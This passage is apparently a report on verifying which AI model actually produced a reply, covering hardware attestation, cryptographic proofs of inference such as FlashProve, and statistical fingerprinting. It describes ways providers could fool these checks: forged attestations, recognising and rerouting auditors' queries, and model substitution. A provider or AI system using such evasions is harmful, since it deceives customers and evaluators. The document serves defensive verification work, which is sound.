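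When the estimate is wrong, it is usually too large. A slow processor or an indirect cable makes a nearby device look further away, but no amount of computing power can make a distant device's reply arrive sooner than the signal's travel time allows. A delay of five milliseconds gives a limit of 750 km even if the device is next door. The method is therefore good at catching false claims of being nearby, but it also rejects some true ones. At short range, it needs extremely fast hardware, because a delay of one microsecond corresponds to 150 metres, which is far too large an error for a car key.

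The key and the clock are used together because a fast reply alone shows only that some device is nearby, while a correct answer alone could have come from anywhere. Stefan Brands and David Chaum combined the two checks in 1993 with a rapid series of one-bit questions, where each correct answer depends on the question. A distant attacker could guess the answers and send them early, but each guess would have a one-in-two chance of being right. The chance of guessing all the answers to 20 questions is about one in a million.

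Both channels still depend on the key. If the key's owner gives a copy to an accomplice who lives near the verifier, the reply will be correct and on time even if the original device is on another continent. The verifier therefore learns only that something holding the key is nearby, and needs other evidence that no other device has a copy. The timing measurement can also be wrong. Researchers have interfered with the signals sent to some commercial short-range radio chips, making the chips misjudge the arrival time and report distances several metres too short.

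### Warheads, seals and cameras

An inspector might have to confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead without learning how the warhead is built. The country that owns the warhead wants to keep the design secret, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers from helping other states make nuclear weapons. The inspector could measure the radiation that passes through the container, but a detailed measurement would reveal too much about the design.

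One approach is to measure *attributes* and compare them with agreed thresholds. The inspector might check whether the object contains plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons grade, and whether its mass exceeds a certain amount. A gamma-ray detector can measure the proportions of different forms of plutonium, and a neutron detector can estimate the mass of one of them, plutonium-240. In this use the two detectors are complementary channels, because the total mass is calculated from both measurements. For example, if plutonium-240 makes up 6% of the plutonium and there are 120 grams of it, the total is two kilograms.

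A lump of weapons-grade plutonium could pass all these tests without being a warhead. *Template* measurement would be more likely to catch it, because it compares the object's whole radiation pattern with that of a reference warhead of the same type. But if the owner provides a fake reference, matching fakes will pass. Inspectors can guard against this by picking the reference warhead at random from missiles in service, since a state that put fakes on its own missiles would weaken its defences.

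In both the attribute and template approaches, an *information barrier* keeps the detailed readings inside the equipment and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail. The owner worries that the equipment might leak secrets, and the inspector worries that it might contain a hidden switch that makes everything pass. They can agree on a simple design, build several identical copies, and let the inspector pick some at random to take away and examine. But if attributes and templates go through the same barrier, one hidden switch would defeat both checks.

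The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on attribute measurements from 1996 to 2002 but never brought them into routine use, so the pairing has not been tested against a real attempt to cheat.

The IAEA has extensive practical experience with seals and cameras, which it uses to check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors use them to test the claim that nobody has removed material since their last visit. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, but not when. A camera records activity in the room, but may miss something if the lights go out. Someone who replaces a broken seal with a good copy may still appear on camera, and someone who blocks the camera still has to get past the seal. When material is hard to remeasure, the agency can use two devices that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. If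 one stops working, inspectors may be able to rely on the other instead of rechecking the whole stock.

Seals and cameras depend on the state's cooperation. In December 2002, North Korea removed seals and disabled cameras at its Yongbyon nuclear site, then expelled the inspectors. The IAEA knew immediately that something was wrong but could no longer track the material. The devices also work only where inspectors know to put them. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had pursued a weapons programme largely outside its declared activities.

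### How far the analogies carry to AI

The login and certificate checks mainly protect an honest party from an outsider. The account holder wants the bank to recognise impostors, and the domain's owner wants the certificate authority to refuse them. An AI company whose claim is false has an interest in defeating the check. It may also control the signing key, the servers and the logs, so a second signature from the company would add no independent evidence.

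As with phishing, evidence from two channels has to concern the same event. Suppose a provider recognises a verifier's test questions and sends them to the claimed model, while ordinary customers get a cheaper one. A fingerprint test would correctly identify the model that answered the test questions, but not the one that answered a customer an hour later. Signed records for both answers would help only if the signature was tied to the model that ran.

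As with checks for web certificates, a verifier can query a model from several accounts and places. This could catch a provider that treats known testers or particular regions differently. If the provider serves the same substitute to everyone, every account will get the same answers, much as diverting traffic across the whole internet defeats certificate checks from every location. The verifier then needs a trusted copy of the claimed model for comparison, or other evidence.

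The closest equivalent of the second compiler is a rerun of a declared computation on hardware that the verifier trusts. Compiling a program twice takes little compute, and a good build process produces the same bits each time. AI computations may give slightly different numbers on different chips, so the verifier may have to accept small discrepancies, which a dishonest prover could exploit. Reruns also have a limit similar to the XZ Utils problem, because a rerun can confirm that the company's declared data and code produce the declared model, but not that the company ran nothing else.

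Distance bounding works well for checking roughly where an AI chip is, because the speed of light limits replies from chips as much as those from car keys. A signed reply within a millisecond could show that a chip's key was within 150 km of a trusted server, which is often enough to tell which country it is in. It could not identify the building or the model, and an attestation relayed from another machine may be genuine but not describe the computer that does the work.

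The analogy with nuclear inspection needs the most care. Inspectors can count, seal and film AI chips, and an information barrier might allow a test on secret weights to reveal only whether the model passed. The analogy is weaker for checks on the model itself. A warhead's radiation comes from material it needs to work, so its owner cannot easily remove this signature and keep the weapon. A model's weights have no comparable physical signature. A hash of the weights can serve as a template, but it would not match a slightly altered copy that behaves almost exactly as before. A template based on behaviour tolerates small changes, but a different model can match it by imitating that behaviour.

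Model weights also differ from warheads because they can be copied. A warhead can't be deployed elsewhere while it stays in a sealed container, but a company may have copied its weights before the inspector sealed the disk. It could then run the copy in another country while the seal stayed intact and the cameras showed nothing unusual.

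## Hardware attestation and cryptographic proof

Sealing a disk of weights doesn't show which copy of them answers customers' questions. A provider can send either of two other kinds of evidence over the internet with a reply, without revealing the weights. *Attestation* is a statement, signed by a chip, about the software the chip is running. A *proof of inference* is a mathematical demonstration that a particular set of weights produces a particular reply.

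### Attestation step by step

Attestation usually involves a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor. The machine's owner can switch it off, but is not supposed to be able to read its memory or change the program inside unnoticed. A check has five steps:

1. During manufacture, the maker gives each chip a secret signing key, which is not supposed to leave the chip, and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
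2. When the machine starts, a small built-in program hashes the next piece of software before running it. That piece hashes the one after it, and so on.
3. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number as a challenge.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the result of the hashing, called the *measurement*, along with the random number and details such as the firmware version.
5. The verifier checks the signature and follows the certificate back to the maker's published root key. It also checks that the maker hasn't revoked the chip's key, and compares the measurement with the one expected for the approved software.

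In step 2, the chip keeps a running value and updates it for each piece of software:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next piece)

Software that loads later can add to this value but cannot set it back, so a malicious component cannot erase the record of its own loading. The random number in step 3 prevents the prover from saving a good report, changing the software, and presenting the old report.

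The program inside the protected area usually puts its own public key into the report. Customers encrypt their questions with that key, so only the attested program can read them. Without this link, a provider could show a genuine report from one machine and answer from another. The start-up measurement also may not include the model's weights, because the program loads them later. For the report to cover the weights, the program has to hash them and add the hash to the report.

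### What a valid report establishes

A valid report shows that something holding a genuine chip's key signed the measurement after the verifier sent its challenge. It doesn't show where the chip is, so designers combine attestation with distance bounding. It also doesn't cover other chips. A company with 10,000 chips could return valid reports from 9,000 of them and use the rest for an undeclared training run.

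The measurement is only a hash, so the verifier needs to know which program it belongs to. A reproducible build from published source code can identify the program, but someone still has to read the source. If the approved program contains a rule that forwards difficult questions to a different server, every report will be valid even though some answers come from another model. A report based on start-up measurements also won't reveal that an attacker later took over the program through a flaw in its code.

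### Two signatures that depend on one host

Large models run on graphics processors, or GPUs, mostly made by Nvidia. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs can produce reports signed with their own keys, but a GPU cannot run a service alone. A host processor, usually from Intel or AMD, runs the main program, sends weights and questions to the GPU, and collects the results. In Nvidia's design, that program runs in a trusted execution environment on the host. Nvidia's driver runs in the same environment, opens an encrypted connection to the GPU, and obtains its report.

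The GPU's report covers the GPU's own firmware and settings. The host provides the evidence about which program is using the GPU and which weights it loaded. A verifier therefore receives two signatures, which trace back to two companies' root keys. They are not independent channels for checking the claim that a certain model answered, because both depend on the host's protected environment for that claim.

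TEE.fail, an attack academics published in October 2025, showed that someone with physical access to a server and cheap equipment could forge attestation reports for Intel, AMD and Nvidia systems. If control of the host is enough to make the GPU's report misleading, the same attacker can defeat both signatures, so the GPU's adds almost nothing to the CPU's.

The makers replied that physical attacks lie outside what their products guarantee. AMD said it planned no mitigation, and Intel said the finding did not change its position. This is a reasonable answer for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, since the bank mainly fears hackers and the cloud's other customers, but it doesn't help a verifier whose prover owns the building and has physical access to the chips. The makers can revoke a key once they learn that someone has extracted it, but a prover who uses a stolen key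 quietly gives them no reason to look. A year after TEE.fail, Song (2026) still objected in *FlashProve-Next*, a preprint from an independent researcher, that attestation shifts trust to the chip vendor's root keys, its firmware and its resistance to *side channels*, which are leaks through things like timing or power use.

Attestation remains useful when the likely cheat is someone without physical access to the hardware, such as a reseller who rents servers in someone else's data centre or an intruder who has broken into the provider's network. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents related tools for protecting model weights and users' data, where the provider wants the protection to work. Attestation also has a low performance overhead. Song cites measurements on Nvidia's H100 in which protected mode reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests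 and by 15.4% with one request at a time. Against an owner with physical access, attestation reports need support from inspectors, seals or cameras that would reveal tampering with the servers.

### A proof for each reply

A proof of inference does not depend on any chip maker. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a prototype called FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) names two threats FlashProve is meant to address: a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money, and an attacker who tampers with the text on its way out.

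The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. For each request, it computes the reply and a proof that the committed weights produce that reply to that question. The client checks the proof against the commitment, the question and the reply, using an ordinary processor and without seeing the weights. If someone has changed the weights or the checked part of the text, the check fails.

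It may seem odd that a client can check a calculation that it could not afford to repeat. A simple test from the 1970s, by the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds, shows how this is possible. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. To test whether A × B = C, a verifier picks a random column of numbers r and checks whether:

A × (B × r) = C × r

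If the matrices have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, computing the full product takes a billion multiplications, while the test takes three million. When the arithmetic is done modulo a prime p, a wrong C passes the test with probability at most 1/p. With a prime near 2⁶⁴, the size FlashProve uses, this probability is less than one in 10¹⁹.

FlashProve has to do more because the client doesn't have the matrices. The provider records the steps of the computation in an enormous table and expands it with a *Reed–Solomon code*, a kind of error-correcting code. If two tables differ in a single entry, their expanded versions differ in a large share of positions, so checking a modest number of random positions is enough to expose a false table. The provider commits to the expanded table before it knows which positions it must disclose, because a hash of the commitment determines them. Random masking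 keeps the disclosed positions from revealing the weights, a property called *zero-knowledge*.

### Size, speed and coverage

The test model was Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for any one token. (A *token* is a word or part of a word.) Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives Anthropic's measurements:

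| Step | Measured figure |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, good for roughly 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 |
| Size of a proof for 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Checking a proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary processing | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

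The proof is several thousand times larger than the text it covers, but a home computer can download and check it. The delay is a bigger problem, because the prover reaches its speed by handling 24 requests together. At 110 tokens per second across the batch, a full set of 1,024-token requests takes nearly four minutes.

Generating a proof takes roughly 70 to 95 times the GPU time of *prompt processing*, in which the machine reads text that already exists. Prompt processing takes less GPU time per token than writing a reply, so the ratio would be lower if the comparison included writing a long answer. Proving every reply in a large service would still take too much GPU time. If a verifier asked for proofs of a random 1% of requests, the extra GPU time would be about 0.7 to 0.95 times that needed to process all the prompts.

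Earlier systems were far slower than FlashProve. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, which took 388 seconds to prove a single inference by a model with 7 billion parameters. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) gives a closer comparison from Anthropic's technical report, in which VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Maverick. FlashProve would need about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens at its average speed. A start-up called Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model but has not published its code.

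The headline figures are for FlashProve's default setting. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a preprint on a competing system, points out that a FlashProve proof normally checks only one token, the one that follows the text in the window, so the rest of the reply could have come from anywhere. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, and Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that Anthropic measured no difference in speed. Users therefore have little reason to accept the default when the whole reply matters. Even with every token checked, a provider could cut a reply short and the shortened version would pass as complete.

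The window is limited to 1,024 tokens, far less than many real conversations. The method works only for *mixture-of-experts* models, which use part of their network for each token. Infobae also reports that Anthropic warned that the time it takes to generate a proof might leak information about the weights. Anthropic has released the code as an unmaintained research prototype and has announced no plan to use it in Claude.

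### The model that runs and the model in the proof

Language models normally compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Rounding makes the result depend on the order of the steps. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and subtracting 1,000 leaves 0, but subtracting first and then adding 4 gives 4. The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on the software and on how many requests it processes together, so the same model can produce slightly different numbers for the same question. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model outputs, and every later token may then differ.

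A proof needs a function with exactly one correct result. FlashProve therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and always picks the highest-scoring token. Ordinary services often pick at random among the likely tokens, and FlashProve does not check this random choice.

According to Solberg, FlashProve's integer model chose a different token from the ordinary 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If mismatches occurred independently at the lower rate, only about one in 1,100 replies of 100 tokens would match throughout. Ticong reports that Anthropic's researchers tested this directly by scoring 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference, and none matched the integer model's first choice at every position.

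An honest provider serving the ordinary model would therefore fail the strict check on nearly every reply that isn't very short. Because the false-alarm rate would be close to 100%, a failed proof would not be evidence of cheating. There are three ways to deal with this, and each involves a tradeoff.

The verifier can relax the check and accept tokens that the integer model ranks slightly below its first choice. This lets more honest replies through, but it may also admit text from a different model that makes similar choices. Under the strict check, a reply passes only if every token is exactly what the committed model would have chosen, so it hardly matters to the client which machine wrote the text. Once the check tolerates deviations, a pass no longer shows how the provider produced the reply, as Ticong notes.

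Alternatively, the provider can serve the integer model itself. Solberg built software for this, and it ran a 32-billion-parameter model as fast as a common 8-bit floating-point version when answering one request at a time. With 32 requests at once, it wrote replies at 79% of the floating-point version's speed. The integer version chose the same next token as the 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions in Wikipedia text, and it predicted the text less well. Integer versions of two other models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Solberg was testing his own system, but the results suggest that customers could use an integer model without losing much quality. Any safety tests would then have to use the integer model too.

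Song takes a third approach, which is to prove parts of the floating-point computation. The provider commits to the weights it really uses and serves requests as usual while recording intermediate results. A hash later selects random pieces of the work, and the provider proves that each piece is correct within a margin for rounding. If a share σ of the computation is bad and the check samples k pieces, the chance of catching it in one attempt is:

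P(caught) = 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

The default design takes 105 samples from each of three groups and is meant to catch a provider when at least half of the work is bad. At that threshold, all 105 samples in a group miss the bad work with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A provider that could make 2⁶⁴ attempts to find a selection that misses it would have only about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of finding one.

The guarantee doesn't hold below the threshold, and Song acknowledges that a provider could skip just under half of the committed work on every reply and still pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much computation for the proof. Song's analysis also excludes cheats designed to get around the checks, and Song estimates that one of them could avoid about 70% of the work of processing a prompt. In tests, the method wrongly rejected none of about 1.85 million pieces of honest computation.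 But the most complete private proof was for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and it took about 100 times as long as producing the reply.

### The proved protocol and the running code

FlashProve uses Lean, a program that mechanically checks mathematical proofs, to establish three properties of its protocol. An honest provider can produce a proof that passes (*completeness*), a false statement has only a negligible chance of passing (*soundness*), and the proof doesn't reveal the weights (*zero knowledge*). The Lean check rules out many errors that human reviewers might miss, but it covers only the protocol as written in Lean.

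Anthropic released two programs for checking proofs. One, written in Lean, is slow, and the soundness theorem covers the proofs it accepts. The other, written in C++ for everyday use, has no such guarantee, although the two agreed on every test proof. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Someone has to read the Lean statements and confirm that they express what a client wants to know.

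The two programs are much like Wheeler's two compilers. A mistake in the C++ code could let a false proof through, and a regulator could guard against this by also running important proofs through the slow program. But if the Lean statement describes the wrong property, both programs could accept the same false claim. The software that produces the proofs has no formal guarantee either. A mistake in that software should not make a false proof pass, because the checking programs do not depend on the prover working correctly, but it could leak the provider's weights.

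### From committed weights to tested weights

A valid proof links a reply to a commitment, which is a string of data that doesn't name the model. A provider could therefore commit to a cheap model, call it by an expensive model's name, and still produce valid proofs. Ticong notes that the client has to get the commitment from a trusted party that vouches for the model's identity. If the commitment comes only from the service being checked, the proof shows only that the reply is consistent with the service's own commitment.

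A safety evaluation could be linked to the model that customers use as follows. Evaluators send their test questions to the service and require a proof for each answer. They check every proof against the same commitment and publish that commitment in their report. A customer who later receives a reply with a valid proof for the same commitment knows that the reply came from the weights the evaluators tested. Anthropic lists this as a possible use of FlashProve, but the proof system only connects the evaluators' answers and the customer's reply to the commitment. The evaluators must still publish the correct commitment, and the customer must compare it with the one used to verify the reply.

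The masking that protects the weights also works for only a limited number of batches, so the provider has to repeat the commitment process after about 16 million requests, which a busy service could reach within days. A new commitment with fresh masking would presumably differ from the old one even if the weights were identical. The provider would then need to prove that both contain the same weights, or the evaluators would have to vouch for the new value.

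Recent tests show why evaluators want such a link. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how several outside organisations tried to test Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's filters screened each question, and the service refused some test prompts or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. If each answer had come with a proof, the testers could have told the two models' answers apart, because each model would have had its own commitment. They still could not have measured how Fable 5 would have answered the diverted questions.

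A reply also depends on more than the weights. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses a policy in Fable's system card to silently give worse help to users whom a filter judged to be developing advanced language models. A proof would expose a provider that did this by switching to other weights. But if the provider added hidden instructions to the user's question, the client could not check the proof because it would not have the full input. Song notes that FlashProve and similar systems do not handle hidden prompts or hidden reasoning, which are both common in commercial services.

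A proof about committed weights doesn't establish how much computation the provider did, either. Song cites research on an attack called Hollow-LLM, which showed that a model can have a very large published architecture but hidden weights that make most of the calculation trivial. A verifier who estimated the computation from the number of parameters would then greatly overestimate it.

### Using attestation and proof together

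Attestation and proof both end in a comparison with a reference value, which is the approved measurement for attestation and the approved commitment for proof. If the verifier gets both reference values from the same register, anyone who can alter that register can defeat both checks. Both checks also cover only the computation the provider presents, so neither would reveal a second, secret service.

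Hardware attestation and cryptographic proof fail for different reasons when used to check which weights produced a reply. A chip key stolen from a server does not help an attacker forge a mathematical proof, and a bug in the program that checks proofs does not help anyone forge a chip's signature. The two methods are therefore much closer to independent than the host's and GPU's signatures are. A proof also works on any hardware, including Google's and Amazon's own chips, and can remain useful as evidence for years. If an attacker steals a chip's key, however, every undated report signed with that key becomes doubtful.

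Attestation can cover things that the proof leaves out. An attested program can include the hidden instructions, the rule for choosing tokens at random and the filters that divert questions, and a verifier who has examined the program knows how it handles them. Attestation can also show that the computation ran on a particular kind of chip in a protected mode. Song's system, like other proofs of inference, shows that the provider has a valid record of the computation, but not which machine ran it.

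Because attestation takes much less computation than a proof, a provider could attach an attestation to every reply and a proof to a small random sample. The verifier would choose the sample after receiving the replies, so the provider could not predict which ones would be checked. If the verifier sampled 1% of replies, a provider that had forged its attestations and substituted 300 replies would have about a 5% chance of avoiding detection because none of the 300 were sampled. Both checks must cover the same model. If the attested program runs the floating-point version and the proof describes the integer version, honest replies in the sample will often fail, and the verifier will not be able to tell them from substituted ones.

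## Testing which model answered

A customer whose provider supplies neither attestations nor proofs can still use the replies as evidence of which model answered. This evidence is the easiest to get, because anyone with an account can collect replies without the provider's help. If the provider also discloses the random numbers it used to choose each token, a verifier with the model's weights can regenerate individual replies and get much stronger evidence.

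### Comparing two samples of text

An honest service gives different answers to the same question, because it usually picks at random among the likely tokens. A verifier therefore has to compare collections of replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this with a *two-sample test*, which estimates whether two collections could have come from the same source. It has four steps:

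1. Choose about 25 prompts, and collect around ten replies to each from the service and from a reference copy of the model.
2. Compare pairs of replies to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character.
3. Calculate the distance between the two collections using the formula below.
4. Draw many pairs of collections from the reference alone and calculate the distance for each pair. Flag the service if its distance is larger than 95% of these.

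distance = average similarity within the service's replies + average similarity within the reference's replies − 2 × average similarity between the two

For example, if replies from the same source agree at 12 positions on average and replies from different sources agree at 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both collections come from the same model with the same settings, the distance is close to zero.

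The *power* of a test is the share of altered models that it detects. In simulations, the median power was 77.4% against changes such as *quantisation*, which saves memory and computation by storing the weights in fewer bits. The test caught every swap between unrelated models, but for some pairs of models in Meta's Llama family, it caught only about three-quarters of swaps.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 *endpoints*, each of which is one provider's service for one model. Nine companies were selling access to four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and the researchers compared their replies with those from the weights Meta had released. Eleven endpoints did not match, even though the test accepted either of two levels of numerical precision. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Replies from one company's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as replies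 from GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model. A change in settings, rather than a different model, could explain this, because that company's replies varied less than those from Meta's weights.

The method has done worse in later tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the method's power to detect quantised versions of smaller models stayed below 20% and was often near 5%, which is no better than flagging services at random. The same paper measured large distances between copies of the same model running on different software, so an honest provider could fail the test.

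Zhang and colleagues audited resellers and found mismatched fingerprints at 11 of 24 endpoints. Their second method was the two-sample test. On services whose models they knew, the test missed 18.67% of substitutes and wrongly flagged 4.67% of honest services. The result also depended on the questions. Gemini-2.5-flash passed the test at all three resellers on competition mathematics but failed at all three on two sets of harmful requests.

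The fingerprint mismatches in that audit may have different causes. At two resellers, the "reasoning" version of DeepSeek's model behaved like the ordinary version, and substituting one for the other is a plausible way to save money. But in four of the eleven cases, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, from the same company. That would not obviously save the reseller money, so some of the mismatches may be errors of the method or come from careless routing. Another three endpoints matched the right model but were unusually far from its official version.

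Zhang and colleagues found the resellers by searching the code published with papers from two 2024 conferences, then looking for other projects that used the same web addresses. Four of the 17 services they identified had closed by the time they wrote up the results. The remaining services could change models at any time, so a passed test applies only to the period when it was run.

### Fingerprints from single tokens

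Language models are bad at choosing at random. When Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. He used these biases as a fingerprint. He gave 165 models ten tasks, such as naming a random city or flipping a coin, each in four languages. He reached the models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers. The study took about 326,000 requests and cost less than $35.

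For each combination, the method compares how often the service and a trusted reference give each answer. It scores the difference from 0 (identical) to 1 (no answers in common) and averages the scores. The verifier accepts the claim if the average is below a threshold. Bruckner reports the *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and false acceptances are equally common.

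| Combinations used | Approximate queries | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 32 | 480 | 8.4% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

With 240 queries, which cost a few cents, a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 9.5. Further queries add little. If the 40 combinations were conditionally independent channels, combining them should have brought the error rate close to zero. It fell slowly instead, which suggests that two models with similar habits on one task tend to have similar habits on the others.

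These rates also somewhat overstate how well the test would work in practice. For each true claim, the trial compared two halves of one model's answers, collected over the same period and mostly from the same providers. The median distance was 0.140 between halves of one sample, 0.227 between providers of the same model, and 0.463 between different models. GPT-4 from OpenAI and GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure were 0.392 apart, so a verifier who used one as the reference for the other might well reject a true claim.

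Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was only 0.141 from an open model in the Qwen family, about the distance Bruckner would expect between two samples from the same model. He presents this as a statistical finding and makes no claim about anyone's intent.

A verifier using this method needs a trusted reference endpoint but not the model's weights. The method does not work on models that always reason before answering, because the first visible token is no longer the first token the model generates. It would also probably miss a provider that sent only a tenth of its requests to another model, since nine in ten answers would still come from the right one.

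### When only some replies come from a substitute

A provider that uses a substitute model for only a small share of replies saves less money but is much harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this case. It relies on the idea that an unusual setting makes every reply in a batch slightly odd, while partial substitution makes a few replies very odd and leaves most normal.

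The verifier runs each reply through its own copy of the claimed model and notes the *surprisal* of each token, which is higher for tokens the model considers less likely. The score for a reply is:

z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

A score near zero means the reply is about as surprising as the model's own writing. The expected value depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a service picks less likely tokens. Providers rarely disclose all their settings, so the test finds the single temperature that brings the batch's scores closest to zero overall. It then counts the replies that still score above 3.

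To decide how many high-scoring replies are too many, the researchers ran the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings. They chose a threshold that should give at most 5% false alarms under each combination. For batches of 200 replies, the thresholds ranged from five to eight.

The researchers tested the method on 26 honest endpoints that served two open models. The highest false-alarm rate at any endpoint was 6.9%. With 200 requests, 10% of which went to a substitute, the test had a power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. The median power was 99%. Their adapted version of Model Equality Testing, calibrated on the same range of settings, had no power in the main comparison. The audits used real replies from the substitutes, but the researchers mixed them with genuine replies themselves, so these power figures do not come from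 detecting substitution by an actual provider.

The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. With long replies, the test detected one version of it, served by the model's developer, at most 7% of the time, even when that version wrote a quarter of the replies. Doubling the number of requests to 400 did not help. A closely related model may write text to which the claimed model assigns a high probability.

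Calibration matters as much as the score. When the researchers left out settings that discourage repetition, the false-alarm rate at the model developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9%. Another endpoint, which according to its documentation added its own instructions to each request, failed between 79% and 99% of audits, although it may have been running the right model. The verifier also needs the model's weights, so outsiders cannot audit a closed model this way.

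Mei and colleagues note that research published in 2026 found that a provider can make one model imitate another's output fingerprint. A provider that recognises the verifier can instead send the verifier's requests to the claimed model. Even if the questions look ordinary, a known account or payment card could identify the verifier.

### Rerunning a reply

A rerun can test a reply that a customer has already received. But reruns don't always reproduce the reply, even when the provider used the model it claimed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the same software ran one prompt 1,000 times with random choice switched off and produced 80 different replies. The cause is the rounding described earlier, which can change one token and therefore all the text after it.

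To avoid this, Karvonen and colleagues have the verifier feed the question and the provider's reply into the claimed model together, rather than generate a new reply. At each position, the model calculates what it would have generated next, given the provider's text up to that point, so a harmless difference at one position doesn't affect later comparisons. Reading text this way is also often three to five times as fast as generating it.

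The method also needs to reproduce the random choices. Computers generate these from a starting number called a *seed*, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Many services add random noise to the model's score for each candidate token and pick the highest total:

total = model's score + temperature × noise

If the provider discloses the seed, the verifier can add the same noise and measure the gap between the highest total and the total for the token the provider chose. If the highest total is 8.31 and the provider's token has 8.30, a tiny rounding difference could have reversed their order. Rounding is a poor explanation if the provider's token has only 5.10.

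In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. To measure how large harmless gaps can be, the researchers ran the correct model on two types of Nvidia GPU, with the work on one chip or split across four. They then set a threshold for the average gap over a batch of tokens and tested altered versions of the model. The method separated 4-bit quantised models from the correct model almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect that a provider had quantised only the model's working memory of the conversation, because over 95% of the tokens may still match after such a small change.

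This limits what the test can establish about a single reply. With a batch of 5,000 tokens, the verifier may learn that something is wrong with the batch but not which reply caused the problem. A provider could weaken the evidence by subtly changing only a few replies.

Allowing for more kinds of honest hardware also makes the test less sensitive. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the standard score could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, but not when the honest examples came from different GPUs. Another widely used program for running models produced gaps as large as those from the quantised working memory. The researchers treated these gaps as too large to be harmless noise, but concede that the user has to decide which gaps are acceptable.

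*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports reproducing outputs bit for bit on several generations of Nvidia chips. This works if the verifier knows the hardware, the software versions, how the provider split the work between chips, and how many requests each chip processed together. That last number changes from moment to moment, so the provider has to record it. The check is then pass or fail. Statistical tests tolerate some variation, which a provider could use to hide messages in the choice of tokens, and requiring an exact match closes that loophole.

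Exact reruns look better suited to a formal inspection, where the verifier can demand detailed logs. Statistical reruns suit a market with many providers and types of hardware. In both cases, the verifier needs the weights, the full input (including any hidden instructions) and the rules for choosing tokens. For sampled text, it also needs the seed.

Seeds take some effort to arrange, but they make the test harder to cheat. When Karvonen and colleagues disguised a quantised model, the seed-based score still detected it, while a simpler score, based only on the probability the claimed model assigns to the reply, did little better than chance. A customer who requests replies with random choice switched off doesn't need a seed, but a dishonest provider could use the correct model for those requests alone.

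### Committing to internal values

Two models that choose the same token still have slightly different internal values, so these values carry more information than the token alone. In a second method, Karvonen and colleagues had the provider send a compressed record of these values, with a few numbers for each token. The verifier reran the text and compared its own record with the provider's. This detected 4-bit quantisation from two tokens, without a shared seed.

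The weakness is that the record does not show which model wrote the text. A provider could write a reply with a cheap model, run it through the claimed model, and send the resulting values, which would match perfectly. The researchers therefore recommend using the internal values together with the seed-based test, which also checks the choice of tokens.

If the verifier asks for internal values only after receiving a reply, the provider can also run the claimed model for the verifier's request and use a substitute for everyone else. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, addresses this by requiring the provider to commit to the values before it knows which ones the verifier will inspect.

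Liu's method uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that translates the values inside a model into a long list of features, few of which are active at once. A check works as follows:

1. For each token, the provider records the 32 strongest features at an agreed layer of the model.
2. It hashes each record and combines the hashes into a *Merkle tree*, which reduces them to a single value. That value is a commitment to the whole list.
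3. It sends the commitment along with the reply.
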